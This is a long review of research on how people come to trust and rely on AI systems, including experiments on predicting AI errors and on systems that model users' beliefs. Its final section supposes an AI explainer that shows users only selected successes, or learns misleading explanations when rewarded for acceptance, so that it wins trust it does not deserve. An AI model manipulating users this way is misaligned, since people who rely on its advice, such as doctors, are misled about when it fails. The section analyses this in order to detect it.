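Because the researchers assigned these traits, the study is better evidence about cause than a correlation between people's beliefs and their trust. But a chatbot instructed to seem incompetent probably also gave worse answers, so people had good reason to trust it less. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also trust a chatbot more if it only sounded competent. Participants rated their trust but didn't have to decide whether to follow the chatbot's advice, so the results can't show whether they would accept more mistakes from a warmer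 chatbot.

### When ratings of trust and decisions diverge

After making their decisions, participants in the study by Colombatto and colleagues rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task and in general. Both ratings correlated fairly well with switching to ChatGPT's answers (r = 0.58 for trust on the task and r = 0.41 for general trust). These correlations are well above the r = 0.25 between trust and agreement in the experiment on student dropouts, perhaps because switching is a better measure of reliance than agreement.

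People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in it in general (r = 0.25), but did not take more of its advice (r = −0.10). The correlation between attributed consciousness and trust on the countries task was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis gave no clear evidence for it.

This pattern makes sense if the questions were about different qualities. A person who says she trusts ChatGPT in general may partly mean that it seems friendly or well-intentioned. Those impressions are little help in deciding whether Colombia has more people than Germany, because all that matters there is whether ChatGPT can answer correctly. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, a general rating can reflect ability, benevolence and integrity, while trust on a factual question depends almost entirely on ability.

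People's habits in answering questionnaires could also contribute. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will rate both ChatGPT's consciousness and her trust in it highly, which creates a correlation. This habit doesn't affect whether she switches answers, because that decision isn't a rating. In a 2019 experiment, Kulms and Kopp also found that human-likeness affected people's stated trust more than their behavior.

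People can also report less trust in an AI than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which people from several cultures reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their moral judgements about as much in response to either. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that people resisted the AI's advice.

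Attributed emotion may matter more for advice that isn't purely factual. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might care more about an AI's capacity for emotion when they ask about relationships or mental health. Kadambi and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more human-like when they discussed relationships or healthy living with it than when they discussed biology or history. They did not rate it as more trustworthy, but they also didn't have to act on what it told them.

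## Does being able to predict an AI's mistakes improve reliance on it?

A person who can predict an AI's mistakes should rely on it better, because they can follow it only where it does well. Experiments show that people can learn to predict a system's failures from feedback on a few dozen examples. There is less evidence that this improves their decisions, and people can understand how a model works without getting better at correcting its mistakes.

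### Prediction as a test of understanding

People can feel they understand an AI after reading an uninformative explanation. They can also correctly describe how it works without knowing what it will do with the next case. Prediction is a stricter test of understanding because each prediction is either right or wrong, however well-informed the person feels. People also need to predict an AI's errors when deciding whether to accept its advice.

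Suppose a program is right about 95% of X-rays from a hospital's fixed machine and 55% of those from its portable one. A doctor is right about 75% of both. She can easily tell which machine took an image, and she sees 50 images from each.

| Right diagnoses | Fixed machine | Portable machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the program | 47.5 | 27.5 | 75 |
| Never follow the program | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
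| Follow it only on fixed-machine images | 47.5 | 37.5 | 85 |
| Follow it only on portable-machine images | 37.5 | 27.5 | 65 |

The doctor and the program are equally accurate overall, so trusting the program more or less in general can't help her. If she followed it on a random half of the images, she would still get 75 right. She gets ten more right by knowing where the program fails, but would get ten fewer right if she mixed up the two machines. If she applied the right rule to 80% of the images from each machine and the reverse rule to the rest, she would get 81 right.

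The doctor also has to know how accurate she is. The program is right about portable images more often than it is wrong, so she might follow it if she considered only its accuracy. But she is right more often than the program on these images, so she should overrule it when they disagree.

### Learning to predict a system's failures

Researchers had tried to build AI that understands people's beliefs and intentions. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues argued that people also need a "theory of AI's mind", a sense of an AI's strengths, weaknesses, beliefs and quirks. They did not expect users to learn an AI's internal workings.

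One study tested people on a system called Vicki, which answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Vicki was right 62.2% of the time on a standard set of questions, compared with 83.3% for people. Many of its errors followed patterns. It often answered "2" to questions that began "How many", and "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, whatever the photograph showed. It also couldn't reject a question, so if someone asked about the colour of a woman's shirt in a photograph with no woman in it, Vicki named a colour.

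In one test, people saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. They didn't see Vicki's answer, because they could have checked it against the photograph. In the other test, people predicted Vicki's exact answer.

People who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images expected it to be right 75% of the time, but it was right about 62% of the time. They often expected it to count correctly, although systems of this kind counted poorly.

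Other participants each saw one question, such as "How many people are there?", with 100 different photographs, and predicted what Vicki would do. During the first 50, some of them found out after each prediction what Vicki had done. The table shows how well people predicted its behaviour on the last 50, when nobody received feedback.

| Correct predictions | No feedback | Feedback | Same guess every time |
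|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Vicki would be right | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% |
| What Vicki would answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% |

The last column shows the score for always predicting success, or always choosing Vicki's most common answer to that question. Feedback improved predictions of failure by 13 percentage points and predictions of answers by 30. About ten of those 30 points could have come from learning Vicki's most common answer. To gain the rest, people had to connect Vicki's answers with what was in the photographs.

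Some of the improvement in predicting failures may also have come from people simply learning that Vicki was usually wrong about a certain kind of question. Someone who saw only counting questions, for example, could predict failure every time. That knowledge would be useful, but it wouldn't help them tell which of Vicki's counts to accept.

The groups were small. The paper reports 28 people in this comparison, but its total of 415 participants implies 56, or 14 people per average.

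People predicted Vicki's answers better after practising on single photographs than after seeing the patterns in its answers laid out. Another group trained on sets of 4 to 16 photographs for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed this shared answer correctly 68.7% of the time during training, but afterwards predicted only 41.6% of its answers to single photographs. People who trained on single photographs were right only 49.3% of the time during training, but did better on the test. Making the patterns in an AI's answers obvious may therefore leave people less prepared to recognise them in a new case.

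Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some people explanations as well as feedback. Each explanation was either a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers or one of two kinds of map showing which parts of the photograph influenced its answer. None of the explanations clearly improved predictions over feedback alone, and some groups did slightly worse. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

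The confidence chart may have failed because Vicki's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. A simple rule based on Vicki's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed or fail only 60% of the time. Another program, which used Vicki's scores for all 1,000 answers, predicted this correctly 81% of the time. The scores therefore contained useful information about Vicki's failures, but the explanations didn't present it in a form people could use.

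The study did not test whether people who could predict Vicki's behaviour would also make better use of its answers. Someone who can see the photograph has little need to predict Vicki's errors, because they can check the answer themselves. A blind person would benefit more from knowing when to doubt Vicki's answers, but participants made their predictions by looking at the photographs. A user who cannot see the photographs could still learn that Vicki counts badly, but could not tell that it would miscount in a particular scene.

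### Errors that follow a simple rule

Whether people can learn to predict an AI's errors depends partly on the errors themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that people learned more easily when to override an AI if its "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, was simple and consistent. A boundary is simple if a few features describe it, and consistent if the AI reliably fails on the cases beyond it. For example, it is easier to learn that an AI fails on images from the portable machine than that it sometimes fails on slightly rotated images of older patients.

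A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose the hospital replaces its program with one that is right on 80% of images from each machine, with no pattern in its errors. The doctor now does best by always following it, which gives 80 correct diagnoses out of 100. With the old program, which was right only 75% of the time, she could get 85 if she had learnt where it failed.

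People may not look for such a pattern. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly assessed their teammates' performance. They expected AI teammates to do better than human ones and to vary less across types of problem. A doctor with that expectation might notice that the program is wrong a quarter of the time and assume that this error rate holds for both machines.

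The quiz players in the study by Gor and colleagues received feedback, and they muted AIs more often on topics where the AIs did badly. This is the kind of selective reliance needed in the X-ray example, though the players' own knowledge of each topic also helped them.

What people learn about an AI's errors can become outdated when its developers change it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that people should have time to get used to a system after each major update. They found informally that people's ability to predict one question-answering system carried over to another, but this might not hold for systems that behave differently.

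### Why understanding may not improve decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a transparent model helps people make better predictions. Participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. They were better at predicting the model's output when it used only a few features and they could see how it combined them. But they were no better at correcting its large mistakes, and could even become less likely to notice them, perhaps because the model's workings distracted them from the flat itself.

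Predicting an AI's errors is also harder than predicting its outputs, because it requires some idea of the right answer. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to the price for each bathroom. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will give a high price to a tiny flat with three bathrooms, but needs some idea of what such a flat is worth to see that the price is too high. Similarly, someone who knows that Vicki will answer "2" still has to count the people in the photograph to know whether that answer is wrong.

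People may also combine the AI's advice badly with their own knowledge. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) describes a mathematical model from MIT in which people can do this by misjudging how capable the AI is or by failing to notice how much of its information they already have. If a doctor and a program both diagnose pneumonia because of the same cloudy patch, their agreement adds little evidence. The doctor may still become more confident, as if she had received an independent second opinion.

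The MIT researchers found that adjusting people's trust in the AI improved joint performance by 2.6 percentage points in a test with questions about physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. The benefit was larger with a more capable AI, which people tended to use less than they should have. The 2.6-point gain is well below the ten points in the X-ray example, where the doctor knew exactly what pattern the AI's errors followed and the pattern was very clear.

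Feedback might make explanations more useful by letting people check what they think they have understood. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 of the studies told participants whether their decisions had been right, according to the wissen.de article *Max-Planck-Institut*. People and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone in studies that gave explanations without feedback, but tended to do better in studies that gave both.

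In this reanalysis, feedback without explanations made no clear difference to the quality of people's decisions, whereas feedback helped people predict Vicki and explanations added nothing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may get better at predicting an AI without making better decisions. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test this directly.

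### Calculating trust from beliefs about an AI

If trust depends on what people believe an AI can and will do, it should be possible to calculate one from the other. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, propose a way to do so. In their framework, a person is unsure what kind of agent they are dealing with and considers several possible models of it. Each model describes what the agent can do, the situation it starts from and its goals. The person also has a "contract" in mind, meaning a standard they expect the agent to meet. The more likely they think it is that the agent will meet the contract, the more they trust it:

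*Estimated chance of success* = sum, over all possible models, of (chance of success if that model is true × chance that the model is true)

Suppose a robot has to lift a heavy block, and a person thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong robot would succeed 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the person should estimate the chance of success as (90% × 0.5) + (10% × 0.5) = 50%. If they then see the robot lift the block, by Bayes' rule their estimate of the chance that it is strong should rise to 90%, and their estimate of the chance that it will succeed next time should rise to 82%. If they see it fail, their estimate of the chance that it will succeed next time should fall to 18%.

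Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when this estimate equals the agent's real chance of meeting the contract. They also give a rule for reliance:

Accept if (*p* × value of success) − ((1 − *p*) × cost of failure) > −(cost of rejecting)

Here *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. If they gain 10 points when it succeeds, lose 30 when it fails and lose 2 for rejecting its help, they should accept only if *p* is above 70%. They would reject the robot's help before seeing it work, when *p* is 50%, and accept it after seeing it succeed. If they stood to lose many more points from a failure, they should reject its help even when *p* is 82%. In this framework, a person can trust an AI to the right degree and still be right not to rely on it.

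Whether trust is appropriate depends on how specific the contract is, meaning what the AI is trusted to do. A doctor who thinks the program is right 75% of the time has appropriate trust if the contract is to diagnose a typical image correctly, but too much trust if it is to diagnose an image from the portable machine, because the program is right less often on those images.

To test whether trust follows beliefs in this way, Zahedi and colleagues had 123 people read about a robot and fill in a trust questionnaire. Participants then watched one of six videos and filled in a similar questionnaire. The videos varied the robot's performance, process or purpose, the three kinds of information that Lee and See distinguished.

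| What the video showed | Overall trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| Robot lifts a heavy block | Higher |
| Robot fails to lift it | Lower |
| Robot puts a block in a bowl the easy way | Higher |
| Robot does so with unnecessary steps | Higher |
| Robot helps the participant's friend win a contest | Higher |
| Robot helps the friend's rival instead | Slightly lower, but not reliably |

Trust fell reliably only when the robot failed at the task. People who watched it move other blocks out of the way for no reason trusted it more than before, although Zahedi and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that the video also showed the robot could do the job. This makes sense, but it means the framework can account for either result, depending on which part of the video changed people's beliefs more, so the experiment is a fairly weak test of the framework.

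The questionnaire may also explain why trust fell little when the robot helped the rival. Its questions about purpose asked whether people had faith that the robot would complete its task, not whether it was on their side, so a robot that stacked blocks well for the rival could still get high ratings. The statistical tests also treated each person's ratings before and after the video as if they came from different people, which could have hidden a real fall in trust. The experiment measured changes in trust but did not test the rule for reliance.

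### Theory of mind and success with a chatbot

Predicting what an AI knows can also help people ask better questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) studied 667 people who answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with and without a chatbot. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people answered 56% correctly on their own. Of the study's two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71% correctly on its own, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% correctly.

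Comparing raw scores could be misleading, since some people may have had harder questions when they worked with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used an item-response model, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For example, on a question of difficulty 0, someone with a solo ability of 0 and an ability of 1.5 with AI would have a 50% chance alone and an 82% chance with AI. On a question of difficulty 1, the chances would be 27% and 62%. Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities were distinct, so measuring someone's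 ability with AI adds information that their solo ability doesn't provide.

GPT-4o improved people's performance by an estimated 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after adjusting for task difficulty and people's ability. People with lower ability gained most, but those with higher ability still did best overall. The two models differed by 32 points on their own but by only 6 in how much they helped people. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) similarly found that an AI's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. The two studies may share data, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

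Selective acceptance alone is unlikely to explain the gain with Llama. Adding 23 points to 56% gives about 79%. If people's errors and Llama's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on only about 73% of the questions, so even someone who always knew which to believe could not reach 79%. The conversations probably produced some right answers that neither would have reached alone, perhaps because people asked for help with a particular step. People and Llama may also have tended to fail on different questions, or Llama's solo test may have understated its ability in conversation.

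Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives, an ability called theory of mind, did better with AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of this ability in what people wrote to the chatbot, according to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells a tool for assessing how people work with AI. Signs of strong theory of mind included telling the chatbot "I'm a beginner in physics", pointing out something it might not know, and asking whether it could be wrong. Signs of weak theory of mind included writing "answer this question" without saying what the question was, and accepting answers without checking them.

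General intelligence should help people with or without a chatbot, so the lack of a link with solo performance suggests a more specific skill. That skill may not be theory of mind, because the same messages could come from someone who writes clearly, knows how chatbots work or makes more effort when using one. The measure also came from the same conversations as the results, so people may have engaged more fully because a conversation was already going well.

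Riedl and Weidmann also found that the AI gave better responses on questions where a person did more perspective-taking than usual. Stable differences between people, such as intelligence, can't explain this. But the questions on which people find it easier to say what they need may also be ones the AI answers well. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people to take the AI's perspective would improve their results.

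In the *Northeastern University* interview, Riedl says theory of mind helps mainly by affecting how people write prompts, which leads the AI to give better answers. This is a different benefit from knowing which answers to reject. The study measured how often people working with AI were right, but did not separately measure how often they accepted correct and incorrect advice. If better prompts raised a chatbot's accuracy from 70% to 85%, someone who accepted every answer would be right 85% of the time but would still accept all of its mistakes.

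## Can an AI that models its user's beliefs help the user trust it correctly?

People usually learn to predict an AI's mistakes through practice and feedback. An AI might speed this up by estimating its user's mistaken beliefs about it and choosing explanations that correct them. Two systems, from 2019 and 2021, tried this with image recognition, and their users became better at predicting the AI. But most of that improvement probably came from the kind of explanation they saw, and little from modelling individual users.

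Suppose two doctors use the X-ray program that does much better on images from the hospital's fixed machine than on those from its portable one. One doctor thinks the program is reliable on both, so she needs to see its record on portable images. The other thinks it is unreliable on both, so he needs to see its record on fixed-machine images. The program could show everyone its full test results, but a busy doctor might not find the relevant part.

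To pick the right information for each doctor, the program would have to represent her belief separately from the facts, as a child does with Sally's belief about the marble. It would also need accurate information about itself. If its developers had never compared its accuracy on the two machines, it could not detect that the first doctor's belief is false, even if it estimated that belief perfectly.

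Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022), in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, argue that theory of mind would let an AI system working in a team with people discover and correct a teammate's false or incomplete beliefs. Their article is conceptual and doesn't test the idea on users.

### A game with blurred photographs

Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, built the idea into a game. The machine had a sharp photograph of a person, while the user saw only a blurred copy and had to work out, for example, whether the person was running or walking. The game went like this:

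1. The machine analyses the sharp photograph and builds a diagram of the body parts it has found and how they fit together.
2. The user picks a question from a list, such as where the person's left arm is.
3. The machine updates its estimate of what the user has understood so far.
4. It answers by unblurring a circle of the user's photograph, which the researchers called a "bubble".
5. The user tries to solve the task, and can ask another question.

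The system uses three diagrams of this kind, which the researchers called "minds". The first is the machine's own interpretation of the photograph. The second is its estimate of the user's interpretation, which starts empty and grows during the game. The third is what the user thinks the machine can detect and how, which the researchers estimated afterwards with a test.

The machine updates its estimate of the user with Bayes' rule:

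P(user's understanding, given the game so far) ∝ P(current question, given that understanding and the earlier exchanges) × P(earlier exchanges, given that understanding) × P(that understanding at the start)

At the start, the AI treats every state of understanding as equally likely. The other probabilities come from how often each question and sequence of bubbles occurred in earlier games. For example, if people who have located the legs tend to ask about the arms next, a question about the arms makes it more likely that this user has located the legs.

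A neural network then chooses the next bubble. It decides which body part to show, how large and sharp the bubble should be, and which of the machine's three methods to illustrate. The machine can detect a part directly, infer it from smaller parts, or infer it from the surrounding body, as when it works out where the right leg is from the outline of the lower body. The network learnt to choose by playing with thousands of online workers. After each bubble, it received a reward:

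*Reward* = (1 ÷ number of bubbles) × e^(success × confidence × satisfaction ÷ cost of the bubbles)

Success is 1 if the user solves the task and −1 if not, and users rate their confidence and satisfaction from 1 to 5. Confidence therefore raises the reward when the user is right and lowers it when the user is wrong, so the network was not rewarded for making people sure of wrong answers. But those answers were about the photograph, and the reward did not depend on whether people had learnt when the machine fails.

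To test what modelling the user added, Akula and colleagues trained a second network without an estimate of the user's understanding. They also tried bubbles that three graduate students had agreed were best for each photograph and task.

| How the bubbles were chosen | Tasks solved | Average number of bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a model of the user | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| Network without one | 77.1% | 28 |
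| Graduate students | 78.9% | 6 |

With 500 games for each network, the difference in tasks solved could be due to chance. Modelling the user mainly saved effort, because players needed fewer than half as many bubbles. But players needed even fewer when students chose the bubbles, and the students seem to have picked one set for each photograph instead of adapting it to each player. A well-chosen fixed explanation may therefore work as well as one that adapts.

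### Justified positive and negative trust

In the second part of the game, people saw new, sharp photographs and predicted what the machine would detect. One question showed four photographs and asked in which of them the machine could correctly find the person's left arm. Akula and colleagues used the answers to calculate two scores:

*Justified positive trust* = cases the machine gets right and the person expects it to get right ÷ all cases the machine gets right

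*Justified negative trust* = cases the machine gets wrong and the person expects it to get wrong ÷ all cases the machine gets wrong

The scores measure predictions, but they correspond to the four outcomes of reliance if a person accepts advice when she expects it to be right and rejects it otherwise. If her justified positive trust is 90%, she accepts 90% of correct advice and underrelies on the other 10%. If her justified negative trust is 50%, she rejects half of the incorrect advice and overrelies on the other half. Someone who always trusts the machine scores 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust, so neither score is very informative alone. *X-ToM* also reports a measure called "reliance", which measures how accurately people predict the machine's output, not how often they follow it.

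The main experiment had 120 participants from a university's psychology department, with no background in computer vision. One group saw only the machine's answers, another also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced those answers, and a third used X-ToM. The X-ToM group scored higher than the other two on both justified positive trust and justified negative trust, and differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The group that saw heat maps did no better than the group that saw only answers.

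Because both scores rose, the X-ToM group had not just become more trusting. They found the explanations more useful, sufficient and detailed than the other groups did, but not clearly more understandable, so their actual understanding seems to have improved more than their sense of it.

This experiment doesn't show that modelling the user caused the improvement. The test covered the machine's three methods, which X-ToM's bubbles illustrated and heat maps don't show. The comparison between the two networks did isolate the user model, but it measured success with blurred photographs, not how well people could predict the machine.

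### Counterfactual explanations

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the bubbles with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change the machine's answer. If an image classifier labels an animal a goat, the explanation might be that the classifier would have chosen "sheep" if the animal had wool and no beard or horns. The researchers called the smallest such set of changes a "fault-line".

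The classifier could have chosen many other labels, so the system has to decide which one to compare with the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "woman". If the user doubts that it can recognise people, the most useful comparison might be with "deer". If the user knows it can recognise people but doubts that it can tell women from men, a comparison with "man" would help more.

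Participants studied 25 images with the classifier's labels, and most groups also saw one type of explanation. They then predicted the classifier's labels for eight new images without seeing any explanations. The table shows *CX-ToM*'s scores for "justified trust".

| What people had studied | Non-experts | Computer vision experts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| A common type of heat map (Grad-CAM) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
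| Fault-lines without user modelling | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with user modelling | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Fault-lines raised non-experts' scores by almost 48 percentage points, and modelling the user added three more. Each non-expert group had 12 people and made 96 predictions in total, so three points is about three predictions. The expert groups had only five people each, so their four-point gain is one or two predictions.

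The user model was also quite simple. It learnt from 15 people which comparisons tended to help, and Akula and colleagues write that they did not try to estimate the true state of a human mind. They removed poor fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to do it, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse.

The figures published in *CX-ToM* don't fit its definition of justified trust as the sum of the positive and negative scores. Someone who always expected the machine to be right would get a sum of 100%, but the paper reports a score of 6.6% for random guessing, which is what a person would get by guessing among about 15 labels. The figures therefore probably show how often people correctly predicted the label. A person who recognises a goat can often predict "goat" without knowing anything about the classifier's errors, so these scores can't show whether people learnt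 when to distrust it.

### When modelling the user is worthwhile

Both systems date from a time when an AI labelled pictures and users chose questions from a list. Later researchers have tried simpler ways of adapting to the user. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, used people's trust ratings to decide when to show explanations. Researchers have also asked whether modelling a person's mind is worth the effort.

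*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) discusses ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built AI coaches for search and rescue teams. The coaches were valuable, but their ability to model teammates was largely redundant because people could do the tasks well without much social interaction. Gurney argues that modelling another mind is useful only when the two sides have different information, and is more useful when the situation is complex. In simple situations it can do harm, because it takes computing power and can lead to a false conclusion.

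A similar argument might explain why user modelling added so little in *CX-ToM*. If most people start with the same false belief, one fixed explanation can correct it for all of them. People who predicted the behaviour of Vicki, the system that answered questions about photographs, often expected it to count correctly, and a single warning about counting might have helped most of them. A user model should matter more when people's beliefs differ, as with the two doctors, but neither experiment selected users whose beliefs differed in this way.

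### Mutual theory of mind

While an AI models its user, the user also forms beliefs about the AI. Researchers call this mutual theory of mind. The user's beliefs about the AI affect what she asks, the AI's model of her affects how it answers, and both can change during the conversation.

In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Kim, Islam and Goel give the example of SAMI, a program that introduces students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. It has served more than 11,000 users. Suppose a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as his current location. When he objects, a new version of the program would find the step where the mistake happened, correct his record and explain what went wrong. The student would then know that SAMI can mistake a birthplace for a current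 location.

However, SAMI tracks facts about its users, not what they believe about SAMI. The paper presents a design, and its claim that such corrections can enhance trust is based on earlier research.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, used mutual theory of mind to interpret interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared human and AI answers, some of them wrong, to questions about electrical engineering. The answers first appeared without labels, and later with "human" and "AI" labels that were either correct or swapped.

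Students said they struggled to trust answers they could not understand. Pal and colleagues suggest that an AI should check what a student already knows before giving a complex answer, and ask the student to explain key ideas back. These checks would give the AI direct evidence of what the student believes, so it would have to guess less. But understanding an answer is different from understanding how the AI reached it or when the AI is likely to be wrong. Making a false answer easier to follow could lead students to trust it more.

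In the interviews, students also said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They often used AI despite distrusting it, because it was available, private and didn't judge them. One student said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

These findings are self-reports from eight people, not measured effects. Students rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 10, but the paper reports no average ratings and no estimate of how much comprehension changes trust. No AI in the study modelled the students. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but often asking an AI for help is not the same as accepting its wrong answers. The student who said he used the AI too much also said he checked its answers.

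### Whether language models can track a user's beliefs

Language models often match or outperform people on written stories like the one about Sally and the marble. But *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models fail when researchers make simple changes to these stories, which suggests that some successes come from shortcuts. The stories may be a poor test of people too. Gurney cites evidence that three-year-olds do much better on the task when their own knowledge of where the marble is doesn't interfere.

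Sohail and colleagues tested models in games instead. In one game, the model played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chose whether to inspect. The opponent adapted to the player, so the player could earn more by anticipating its reaction. The researchers also told some models to predict the opponent's choice before making their own. The table shows average points per round.

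| Model | Points, ordinary instructions | Points, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 with the extra instruction. In another game, based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents at three levels of sophistication and did better than people. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more capable.

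The extra instruction helped Gemini and DeepSeek even though their predictions were no better than chance. Across the groups, players that changed their choices more often also earned more, so the instruction may have helped by making the models vary their choices. A good result in such a game therefore doesn't prove that a model represented its opponent's beliefs accurately.

Tracking a real user also differs from tracking an opponent in these games, where the model had two or three options and was shown the opponent's choice after every round. A doctor using an AI rarely states what she believes about it, and she may accept an answer because she trusts the AI, agrees with the answer or is in a hurry.

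In a direct test, users would predict whether the AI will be right in new cases, and the AI would predict each user's answers. The AI would have to do better than a program that assumes every user has the average beliefs. The X-ToM experiments compared the user's picture of the AI with the AI itself, but did not compare the AI's estimate of the user's beliefs with what the user actually thought.

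Researchers don't agree on what such a test should measure. In *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon and colleagues describe a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand theory of mind. They also report that the psychologist Geoff Bird, one of the workshop's main speakers, called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks.

### How language models judge people

An AI that models its user may also have to judge how reliable the user is. If a doctor tells a chatbot that its diagnosis is wrong, how the chatbot should respond depends partly on how likely she is to be right.

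Steigman (2026), in *Do you feel 'judged' by AI?*, describes Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover's study *A closer look at how large language models "trust" humans*, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. The study compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models with those of about a thousand people. The decisions included how much money to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. Like the human participants, the models favoured people who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned.

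The models' decisions also varied with age, religion and sometimes gender, even when every other detail was identical. The models often treated older people better, but sometimes worse. Different models could judge the same person differently, and Dover says their biases can be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. Steigman's article gives no figures for the size of these biases.

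The models were judging people in invented situations, not deciding how to explain themselves to a user. But if similar biases affected an AI's estimate of what its user knows, it might give two doctors with the same false belief different explanations because of their ages, which could leave one of them still holding that belief.

Asking a model about its own tendencies is unlikely to reveal such problems. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models a questionnaire about how readily they trust others, then had them choose whom to entrust with a task in simulated situations. Their answers did not predict their decisions. Llama-2-7B rated its trust as low but delegated tasks generously, even to agents that had given it reason not to, while Qwen2.5-7B rated its trust as high but was cautious. People's trust ratings also predict their behaviour poorly, though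 Plebe thinks the models' high ratings probably reflect training that encourages agreeable answers.

### Correction or persuasion

A system that can estimate people's beliefs could also use them to win trust it doesn't deserve. Suppose the program estimates that the second doctor distrusts it because she once saw it miss a case of pneumonia. It could show her its full record on images like the one in front of her, or only a selection of its successes. Both might raise her trust, but only the full record would help her judge when to rely on the program. Williams and colleagues list using social techniques to manipulate others among the skills that make up social intelligence.

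Whether such a system helps users trust it correctly could depend on the reward its developer chooses. A system rewarded whenever users accept its advice would learn to do whatever increases acceptance, including giving misleading explanations. If it were instead rewarded when users accurately predict its successes and failures, it would have to teach them about its failures too.

In the following invented example, correction and persuasion raise a doctor's justified positive trust by the same amount. Each diagnosis is a yes/no decision, and the doctor accepts the program's advice whenever she expects it to be right.

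| | Before | After correction | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified positive trust | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Justified negative trust | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Right diagnoses, if the program is right in 80 of 100 cases | 70 | 87 | 77 |
| Right diagnoses, if the program is right in 50 of 100 cases | 62.5 | 82.5 | 57.5 |

As with explanations in general, we can tell the two apart by looking at how people respond to the program's mistakes. The X-ToM experiment passes this test because justified negative trust rose along with justified positive trust. However, participants only made predictions and had no advice to accept or reject.

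A stronger test would randomly give people either a reliable AI or an unreliable one, each with an explainer that adapts to its user. If the explainer corrects beliefs, trust should rise among people who underestimate the reliable AI and fall among people who overestimate the unreliable one. If trust rises in both groups, the explainer is persuading people to trust the AI regardless of its reliability. The test would also give some participants explanations chosen for someone else. If those worked just as well, the benefit would come from the explanations themselves, not from modelling the user.
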